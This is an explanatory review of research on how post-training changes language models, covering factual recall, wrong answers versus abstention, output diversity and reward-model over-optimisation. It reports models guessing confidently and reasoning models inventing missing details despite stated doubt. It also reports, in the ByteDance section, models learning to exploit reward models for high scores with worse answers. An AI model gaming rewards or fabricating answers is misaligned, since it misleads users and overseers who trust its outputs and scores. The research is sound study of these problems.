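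Their main comparison used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the base model a few finished examples, then had it complete statements such as "The total area of Vygozero is". They sampled at least 64 completions per question and kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model answered through its chat format, with a detailed prompt, its own examples and a step that checked each candidate answer. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall. A model also gets full marks for giving no answer when none exists, so its willingness to answer affects the result.

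| Relation | Tuned model, chat | Base model, completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchange listings | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Land borders | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |
| All questions | 0.568 | 0.684 | 0.116 |

The base model scored higher on every relation. Its lead was largest for exact numbers and almost disappeared for land borders, where both models scored well. The result for awards is weak evidence because the test included only ten awards.

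### Weights or prompts?

The two systems differed in both the model and how it was prompted, so the lead of 0.116 could have come from either. Khalil and Mourad therefore ran the completion system on both versions of Gemma 3 27B, changing only the weights. The tuned version still scored 0.085 lower, about three-quarters of the original difference. The rest came from the chat system.

A smaller test on 100 questions about area suggests that completion prompts, which may favor base models, were not the main reason the tuned model did worse. Its most frequent answer was right 59% of the time in chat and 58% with completion prompts, compared with 88% for the base model. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of about 30 points.

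The loss varied by model. With the full completion system, Gemma 3 12B also lost 0.085 after tuning, but Mistral-Nemo lost only 0.016 and the older Gemma 2 27B lost nothing. Instruction tuning therefore does not necessarily damage recall, and the effect seems to depend on how the developer did it. Because the study compares only base models with finished ones, its results do not show which training stage caused the losses.

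Khalil and Mourad say that the tuned model forgot facts, but they have stronger evidence that its recall dropped. In the test on area, the base model gave the right answer at least once in 8 to 12 attempts for 95% of questions, and the tuned model did so for 69%. A model can still hold an answer that it gives too rarely to show up in that many attempts. If the chance of giving the answer on each attempt falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 12 attempts falls from 46% to 11%. Another prompt or a little more training might still bring out the answer.

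### Evidence from other tests of knowledge

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of how well models know statistics about the US population, such as rates of diabetes by age, sex and income. It compared five base models with their tuned versions on 94 tasks. By contrast with the results above, the tuned version in every pair did as well as the base model or better on average, although it did worse on some individual tasks.

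One of the pairs was Gemma 3 27B, which lost recall in Khalil and Mourad's tests. The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Plečko and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and compared the model's probabilities with survey data. This format suits tuned models, and the models had little knowledge to lose. The best open model averaged only 17 out of 100 when asked about individuals and 33 when asked directly for probabilities, on a scale where 0 meant doing no better than a simple guess.

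Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, compared six base models with their chat versions on sentence completion, a format that suits base models. They gave each model the beginnings of sentences from scientific papers and checked how highly it ranked the technical term that came next. They used ranks instead of probabilities because tuning changes how confident a model is. The base versions generally did better. After tuning, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B got worse in all four fields, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 1.5B lost less and occasionally improved. Chat models have less practice at continuing scientific papers, so some of the loss may reflect the task rather than missing knowledge.

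Khalil and Mourad's experiment is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence about recall, because it tested the tuned model in both formats and then changed only the weights. But it covers only four pairs of models, and two of those pairs showed little or no loss, so a developer who needs accurate recall would have to test the models they are considering. Khalil and Mourad chose their models using about 100 questions and roughly an hour of computing on one graphics processor per model.

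## Thirty-two models compared: more right answers, fewer non-answers, more errors

Most benchmarks count a wrong answer and a missing answer as the same failure, but users can see that an answer is missing and may not notice that one is wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) counted the two separately for 32 models. Larger models and models with more post-training generally gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they left fewer questions unanswered.

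### Five tasks and fifteen phrasings

The study covered ten GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open research project. Some were base models, and others had gone through instruction tuning, RLHF or both. Each model worked on five kinds of task:

- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
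- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming text, for example by shortening the talks in a conference schedule

The researchers asked the models each question in 15 phrasings, most of them adapted from textbooks, exams and the internet. They scored the resulting answers, about 4.2 million in total, with automatic rules.

Post-training made the models less sensitive to phrasing, though their answers to some questions still depended on it. The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA could solve some easy problems only with certain wordings, even in a task as unambiguous as addition.

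### Right, wrong or no answer

The scoring rules classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant response is one that doesn't answer the question, such as an admission of ignorance, a refusal on ethical grounds or irrelevant text.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after tuning, with these results:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30 | 20 | 50 |
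| After tuning | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but the number of wrong answers doubles, because the model attempts 40 more of the 100 questions, adding 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The share of its answers that are right falls slightly, from 60% to 56%.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

wrong / (wrong + no answer)

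In the example, this share rises from 29% (20/70) to 80% (40/50). A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show the improvement but not this change.

### What the paired models add

In the GPT family, non-answers became much rarer between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and wrong answers increasingly replaced them. Non-answers rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. But these models differ in size and training data as well as post-training, so the trend does not show which difference caused the change.

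The other two families include pairs of models with the same pretraining. BLOOM comes in six sizes, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and each has a BLOOMz counterpart with instruction tuning but no RLHF. The tuning added only about 2% to 3% to the training compute. The LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters have chat versions that went through RLHF and safety training.

When Zhou and colleagues plotted these pairs and the other base models with known compute against training compute, the tuned models had far fewer non-answers and far more wrong answers. Human feedback cannot be the only cause, since BLOOMz had no RLHF. The shift was milder in the LLaMA family, but RLHF may not be the reason, because the families also differ in pretraining and in the rest of their tuning. The comparison within the largest BLOOM pair is slightly uneven because the researchers ran the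 tuned version in compressed form.

Larger base models gave more right answers than smaller ones, but also considerably more wrong answers. Some of the shift from non-answers to errors therefore happens without any post-training.

### Errors on questions people find easy

Users could work around a model's errors if it failed only on hard questions. To test whether models fail this way, the researchers surveyed participants and used the results to convert simple features, such as the number of letters in an anagram, into a scale of difficulty for people from 0 to 100. A score of 35 means people expect the average person to fail 35% of the time. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "efe" scores 18.

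Models got more questions wrong as difficulty rose, but they also failed on some of the easiest. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level of any task, with science scores adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It came close to having a safe range of difficulty only in science, where it was almost perfect on easy questions.

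The evidence is weaker for geography because the "easy" questions may not be easy. All three of the paper's example questions score above 91, so most people would expect to fail them. Short anagrams have a different problem in that they may be harder for models than they look to people, because models process text as tokens, not letters.

Non-answers also showed only a few weak correlations with difficulty, whereas a careful test-taker would skip more questions as they got harder. As difficulty rose, wrong answers nearly always increased faster than non-answers.

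### Whether people notice the errors

In a second survey, participants marked models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. According to Futurism, they misjudged the answers between 10% and 40% of the time. The most dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer as right, was rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Participants could tell when a question was hard, but they still often accepted wrong answers to it.

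Most participants were not experts, so specialists checking answers in their own field might do better. The survey also did not test whether RLHF makes wrong answers more persuasive.

### Were the base models being careful?

The main objection to the study is that a base model's non-answer is often not a sign of caution. The model may be continuing the text, as GPT-3 did when it wrote exam options instead of an answer. Tuning then teaches it to attempt the question, and some of its attempts are wrong.

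The study's data largely support this objection. The base models' non-answers were mostly text that nobody could interpret as an answer, while tuned models more often said that they did not know. Zhou and colleagues call that a positive trend, but they found it inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in non-answers. The results therefore show that users of tuned models encounter plausible wrong answers more often, but not that tuning removed caution the base models had.

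Tuning looks better on a test that counts only meaningful abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model passes if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or asks for the missing detail. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

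The researchers followed a Llama 3.1 base model through the stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the rate of proper abstention in most categories, including questions with false premises. The exception was questions whose background information lacks a key detail, for which the rate fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. RLVR, the final stage, then lowered abstention.

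These results are compatible with the *Nature* study because the questions differ. The *Nature* questions all have answers, so a model has to recognise when it can't find them, whereas most *AbstentionBench* questions are defective or have no agreed answer. A model can learn to challenge a false premise and still guess at an anagram it can't solve.

### Why grading can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because of how developers grade them. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy even if p is only 1%.

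Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful response may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns on average:

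p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. With t = 0, there is no penalty, and the model should always guess.

The argument proves which strategy earns the highest score, but not how strongly benchmark scores shape models. Kalai and colleagues say developers use these scores to choose data, algorithms and models for release, which is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. Scoring affects the model more directly in RLVR, where the all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this reward is why abstention fell at that stage of the Tülu 3 recipe.

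The errors originate in pretraining rather than grading. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated base model will make mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases, but a grader that gives no credit for that answer discourages it.

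### Do newer models abstain better?

The *Nature* study's models were already dated when it appeared. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better on examples from the paper that GPT-4 had failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published examples where o1-preview and three other models still failed. For instance, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Neither set of examples measures how often such errors occur.

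*AbstentionBench*, which does measure this, found that two models with extra training in reasoning abstained properly 24% less often, on average, than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects of much of that training. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but fail to say so.

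A system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results for both kinds of model, so part of the problem is the models' default behavior. Model size made almost no difference.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested six models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how answers would be scored. The table gives percentages of all questions. The percentages for the last four models are approximate because they come from rounded scores with and without a penalty for errors.

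| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 |

Accuracy can be misleading. Of OpenAI's two small models, o4-mini is almost 5 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

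That second test also shows that GPT-5-mini's non-answers, unlike most of those from the old base models, reflected real caution, because it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points. Right answers accounted for only 5.8 of those points and wrong answers for 55.9.

Among the larger models, Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than the others but almost never declined to answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered. All six models date from 2025 and have since had successors. The test measures how well finished assistants abstain, but it included no base models, so it can't show how post-training changed that ability.

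Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way to reduce errors. Each of the four larger models answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. For Grok 4, this cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15% but also lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%. A developer comparing versions by accuracy would reject the change, but if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, Grok 4's average score would rise from 0.02 to 0.21.

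Telling the models the scoring rule helped only partly. They abstained more when the penalty for wrong answers was larger, but they still answered too often. Under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four larger models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

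## Olmo checkpoints: what each training stage changes

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints (saved copies) of its Olmo models from each stage of training: the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after DPO on preference pairs, and after RLVR, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. It also publishes the training data. Researchers can therefore give every checkpoint the same test and see after which stage the score changes. Tests of finished assistants alone can't show which stage made a model guess, refuse or repeat itself.

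OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), follows the Tülu 3 recipe. Its successor, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), has 7 or 32 billion parameters and comes in three lines. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

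### Why a stage is not a clean experiment

Each stage changes the data as well as the training method. If answers become less varied after SFT, the cause could be SFT in general or the particular answers that the model learned to imitate. The checkpoints also show only how DPO affects a model that has already gone through SFT, not how it would affect a base model.

Olmo 3 adds two complications. The last part of base-model training included instruction data and written-out reasoning, so the base model had already seen the kind of material used in post-training. The developers also started Instruct from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so its "SFT stage" includes two rounds of SFT. In a trial with an earlier version of the 7B model, this starting point raised the average over ten benchmarks by 3.3 points.

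### What RLVR adds after preference training

The table gives Ettinger and colleagues' scores for the Instruct models. AIME tests competition maths, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as limits on format. PopQA asks short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. AlpacaEval measures a model's win rate against a reference model, as judged by another language model and corrected for length.

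| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

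DPO improved nearly everything, including maths, and roughly doubled the smaller model's win rate. RLVR then helped most on tasks where a program can check the answer. It did little for exam questions and lowered AlpacaEval and PopQA scores. The PopQA score fell in all four Think and Instruct models, by 1.0 to 6.6 points. Repeated runs of that test typically differ by less than 0.2 points, so test noise doesn't explain the drops.

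The pattern continued when the developers extended the 32B Think model's RLVR run from 750 steps to 2,300. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, and they report that performance had not yet levelled off.

Besides automatic checks, Olmo 3's last stage uses a language model's judgement as the reward for general chat prompts, so these gains don't come from the checks alone. In tests on the 7B Think model, reinforcement learning generally worked better after DPO than directly after SFT. Some of the improvement that appears at the RLVR stage therefore depends on the preference training before it.

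### Factual claims: more said, then more withheld

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, checked the facts in long answers from the 7B Instruct checkpoints. They asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and for descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects from the WildHalu test. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page. One language model split each answer into single claims, and another compared the claims with Wikipedia or search results.

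| | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: refusals | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Biographies: share of claims supported | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| WildHalu: refusals | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 6,939 | 7,566 | 7,235 |
| WildHalu: share of claims supported | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

After DPO, the model made more supported claims on both tests and also refused more often. Judging by the percentages, unsupported claims on biographies fell from about 10,500 to 6,200 after DPO, then to about 4,500 after RLVR.

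Refusals explain much of this. The SFT and DPO checkpoints both made about 21 unsupported claims per biography, but the DPO checkpoint wrote only 300 biographies, compared with 491 for SFT, and made nearly twice as many supported claims in each. If it mostly declined to write about obscure people, the remaining biographies were easier. On WildHalu, where refusals stayed rare, DPO added both supported and unsupported claims, and the supported share fell slightly. RLVR then removed about 330 claims of each kind.

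FActScore, a common summary score, makes the improvement look larger because it counts every refusal as a perfect answer. On biographies it rose from 34.7 to 66.3 after DPO, but 200 refusals contributed 40 of the 66.3 points.

The same shift may explain part of the PopQA result. If RLVR made the model less likely to state a fact when its confidence was low, the missing answer would count as wrong on PopQA. RLVR could also have made facts harder to recall. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

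Becker and colleagues also show how much the results depend on the training data. They tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on about 3,500 question-and-answer pairs, using SFT alone. In one version, they tested the base model on each factual claim in the answers and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. This raised the share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu, higher than any of the three official checkpoints, and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. But the model refused more often and made fewer supported claims in total.

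A more controlled test on Qwen3 4B kept the number of examples and refusals fixed and changed only which claims remained. When the base model knew those claims, 51.8% of the claims in the tuned model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.1% when it didn't. A pipeline with different SFT data might therefore have left less for DPO and RLVR to fix.

### Recall of information in the prompt

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests a different kind of recall on OLMo 2 7B. The prompts list several names, each paired with a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a request for one name's task. The model only has to find the right pairing in the prompt, so it needs no stored facts.

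The base model failed 194 of 400 trials. After SFT it failed 58, after DPO 49 and after RLVR 48. The drop of nine between SFT and DPO could be due to chance, so nearly all the measurable improvement came from SFT.

The base model already had much of the information it needed to choose the right task. A probe trained on its internal activity identified the right task in 79% of trials, while the model itself chose correctly in only 52%. After SFT, the probe reached 95%. This fits the view that tuning partly teaches a model to use what it already represents, although Ravulapalli and Chadha stress that a successful probe doesn't explain why the model answered wrongly. The result is hard to check because the paper's source package omits the raw data behind these figures.

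Reinforcement learning can also damage this kind of recall. In an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model trained only on code, accuracy with ten pairings in the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

### Where answers become less varied

A base model gives more varied answers than an assistant when asked the same question many times. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the point in training where this variety is lost. They took 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters and generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from maths to story writing. They measured variety by using software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaging the distance between pairs of answers. The table gives the variety left after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

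| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came at SFT, while Instruct lost a good deal more at DPO. Both went through the same sequence of methods, so the method alone can't determine where the loss occurs. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data as the explanation. Think's SFT examples were about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning written by only two models, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the Think SFT checkpoint, and its own round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62%, which left more for DPO to remove.

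Broader data delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it, and both lines ended at about the same level. RL-Zero kept most of its variety but gave much worse answers. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Making the Think models answer without written reasoning lowered their accuracy and didn't restore variety.

OLMo 2 shows a similar pattern on a different measure. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng used a separate base model to measure how hard the last of ten answers to the same prompt was to predict from the other nine, with a correction for incoherent text. On 150 everyday requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the fall and RLVR for almost none.

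### How large is the loss in other models?

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger difference for Qwen3-14B. Liu sampled ten answers from the base and tuned models to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, then grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters. The ten answers formed an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the tuned model. All ten fell into one group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model.

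These figures depend heavily on answer length. The test cut answers off at 40 tokens, and short answers to the same question tend to look alike. When Liu raised the limit to 200 tokens on 50 of the questions, the tuned model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Longer texts overlap less even if they make the same point, so the higher figure may overstate variety in meaning. Across all 790 questions, the ten answers fell into a single group for 79% of questions when grouped by meaning, compared with 40% when grouped by spelling.

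Other recipes reduced variety much less on the same test. The average for Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B, fell from 9.28 groups for the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. For Tülu 3 8B, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR. Liu names DPO as the main cause of collapse because the share of Zephyr's questions with a single group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But that is an increase from three questions to eight, and SFT reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did.

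### When less variety is a loss

Some of the lost variety is wrong answers. Suppose a base model attempts a sum sixteen times and gives the right answer eight times and eight different wrong answers. A tuned model that is right all sixteen times is less varied but more useful. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The remaining share was 38% on a second coding test, 57% to 64% on maths, and 83% on following precise instructions.

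Even if training does narrow the range of correct answers, that may not matter to someone who asks only once. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised that by 24 points. The Think model gained only 0.4 points from the same vote, but it was already right 93% of the time. The narrowing becomes a disadvantage when a user can check many attempts and keep the best. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first try (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer within 16 tries (95.7% against 98.2%).

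Comparing samples also becomes a less reliable way to spot errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times shows no disagreement. Liu notes that on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten of the tuned model's answers fell into one group, methods based on comparing samples can do no better than chance.

Tuning made stories less varied, even though stories have no wrong answers to remove. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Think's vocabulary became more varied as its stories grew more alike in meaning, which partly hid the similarity. A language model acting as judge preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. A person who wants one story is better off with a tuned model, but thirty students using the same prompt would get rather similar stories.

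The loss of variety may be most serious on contested questions. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes disputed political and moral topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety. The measure can't show whether the model dropped a particular viewpoint or phrased the same range of views more uniformly.

### Preference pairs that come from models

Olmo 3's preference pairs for DPO come largely from language models. The Think line used about 200,000 pairs made by Delta Learning, a method that takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The method relies on the stronger model's answer being better, so nobody has to compare the two. The Instruct line used about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model judged. Its developers also adjusted the pairs to encourage shorter answers.

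Cost is one reason for this. Lambert describes about $500,000 as a small contract for human preference data, and says buyers often have to discard part of the early batches. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and models for their latest assistants.

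The DPO results above are therefore good evidence about training on comparisons, but weak evidence about human feedback. For example, refusals on biographies rose from 9 to 200, but human raters rewarding caution can't have caused this unless their preferences reached Olmo indirectly, through the models that wrote or judged its training answers. The same limit applies to the results on variety, because answers can become uniform either when people agree on what they like or when a few models wrote all the preferred examples.

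AlpacaEval has a related weakness because its judge is also a language model. A DPO checkpoint trained on model-generated preferences may score well partly because the judge tends to favor similar answers. InstructGPT's win rates came from people, so they are more direct evidence of what human raters prefer. To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers would need to run DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once with human comparisons and once with model-generated ones.

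## Optimising harder against a reward model: diminishing returns, over-optimisation and length

Developers can scale up the reward model, the number of comparisons and prompts, and the amount of training in RLHF. Each helps at first, but most of the gains level off early. Enough training can even make answers worse while the reward model's scores keep rising, a problem called over-optimisation. A common symptom is answers that grow longer without getting better.

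### Where the gains flatten

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) varied these parts separately. They trained more than 20 models, mainly versions of GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on human preferences and on maths and coding answers marked right or wrong, so the results cover more than human feedback.

The table gives their results for the 9-billion-parameter model after PPO, as percentages of correct answers. The number of answers is how many the model wrote and learned from for each training prompt.

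| Training | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

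Going from 4 answers to 16 raised the average score by 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and by 0.1 with the larger one. Using the larger reward model helped more, but it slightly lowered MMLU scores and gave worse results than the smaller one on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human preferences.

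Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers raised accuracy considerably more than training the language model against it. The reward model was therefore not the only bottleneck, since it could identify good answers that the language model did not reliably give after training.

More prompts did not help much either. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily, but accuracy on maths and coding improved quickly and then levelled off. By contrast, Olmo 3's maths scores were still rising at the end of its RLVR run. Training the reward model on more data was more useful. In a test on maths, its ability to pick good answers rose almost linearly with the number of different questions in its training data, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same ones.

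Larger language models gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench was 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter language model and 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. A stronger model has less room to improve, and a much smaller reward model may also score its answers less accurately, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

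### When more prompts made answers worse

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million newly collected prompts to an original set of one million (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The overall test score was 37.7 both with the original prompts and with all six million. In the larger run, the score peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

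To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. Their main reward model compared each answer with a reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the SFT model, as chosen by another reward model.

The model's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which suggested that they were nearly always better than the references. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse. The model had learned patterns that raised the score without improving the answer, and the problem was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

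Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, on which the model had not learned to exploit the reward model, and trained on coding and maths first. The overall score rose to 38.8. For a larger model, human ratings rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

Shen and colleagues found that using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% lowered performance, and they conclude that good prompts are scarce. Their selection method suggests a more specific reason, since a larger share would include higher-scoring prompts, where exploitation of the reward model was more common. If so, the result reflects a weakness in the reward model more than a general limit on useful prompts. They also found that the model's answers became steadily less varied during training, which they consider a second obstacle to further gains.

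### Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for people

Studying over-optimisation directly would require people to rate a very large number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

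They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it makes high-scoring answers more common, so it also has a KL distance from the starting model, equal to log n − (n − 1)/n.

With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score, with d as the square root of KL:

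best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in true reward over the starting model. The constant a reflects how quickly the reward rises at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

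Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The true reward then changes as follows:

| d | KL | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4, where the answer with the best proxy score is no better than one picked at random. Choosing from about six answers gives three-quarters of the maximum gain, and sampling more than about 150 makes the chosen answer worse on average.

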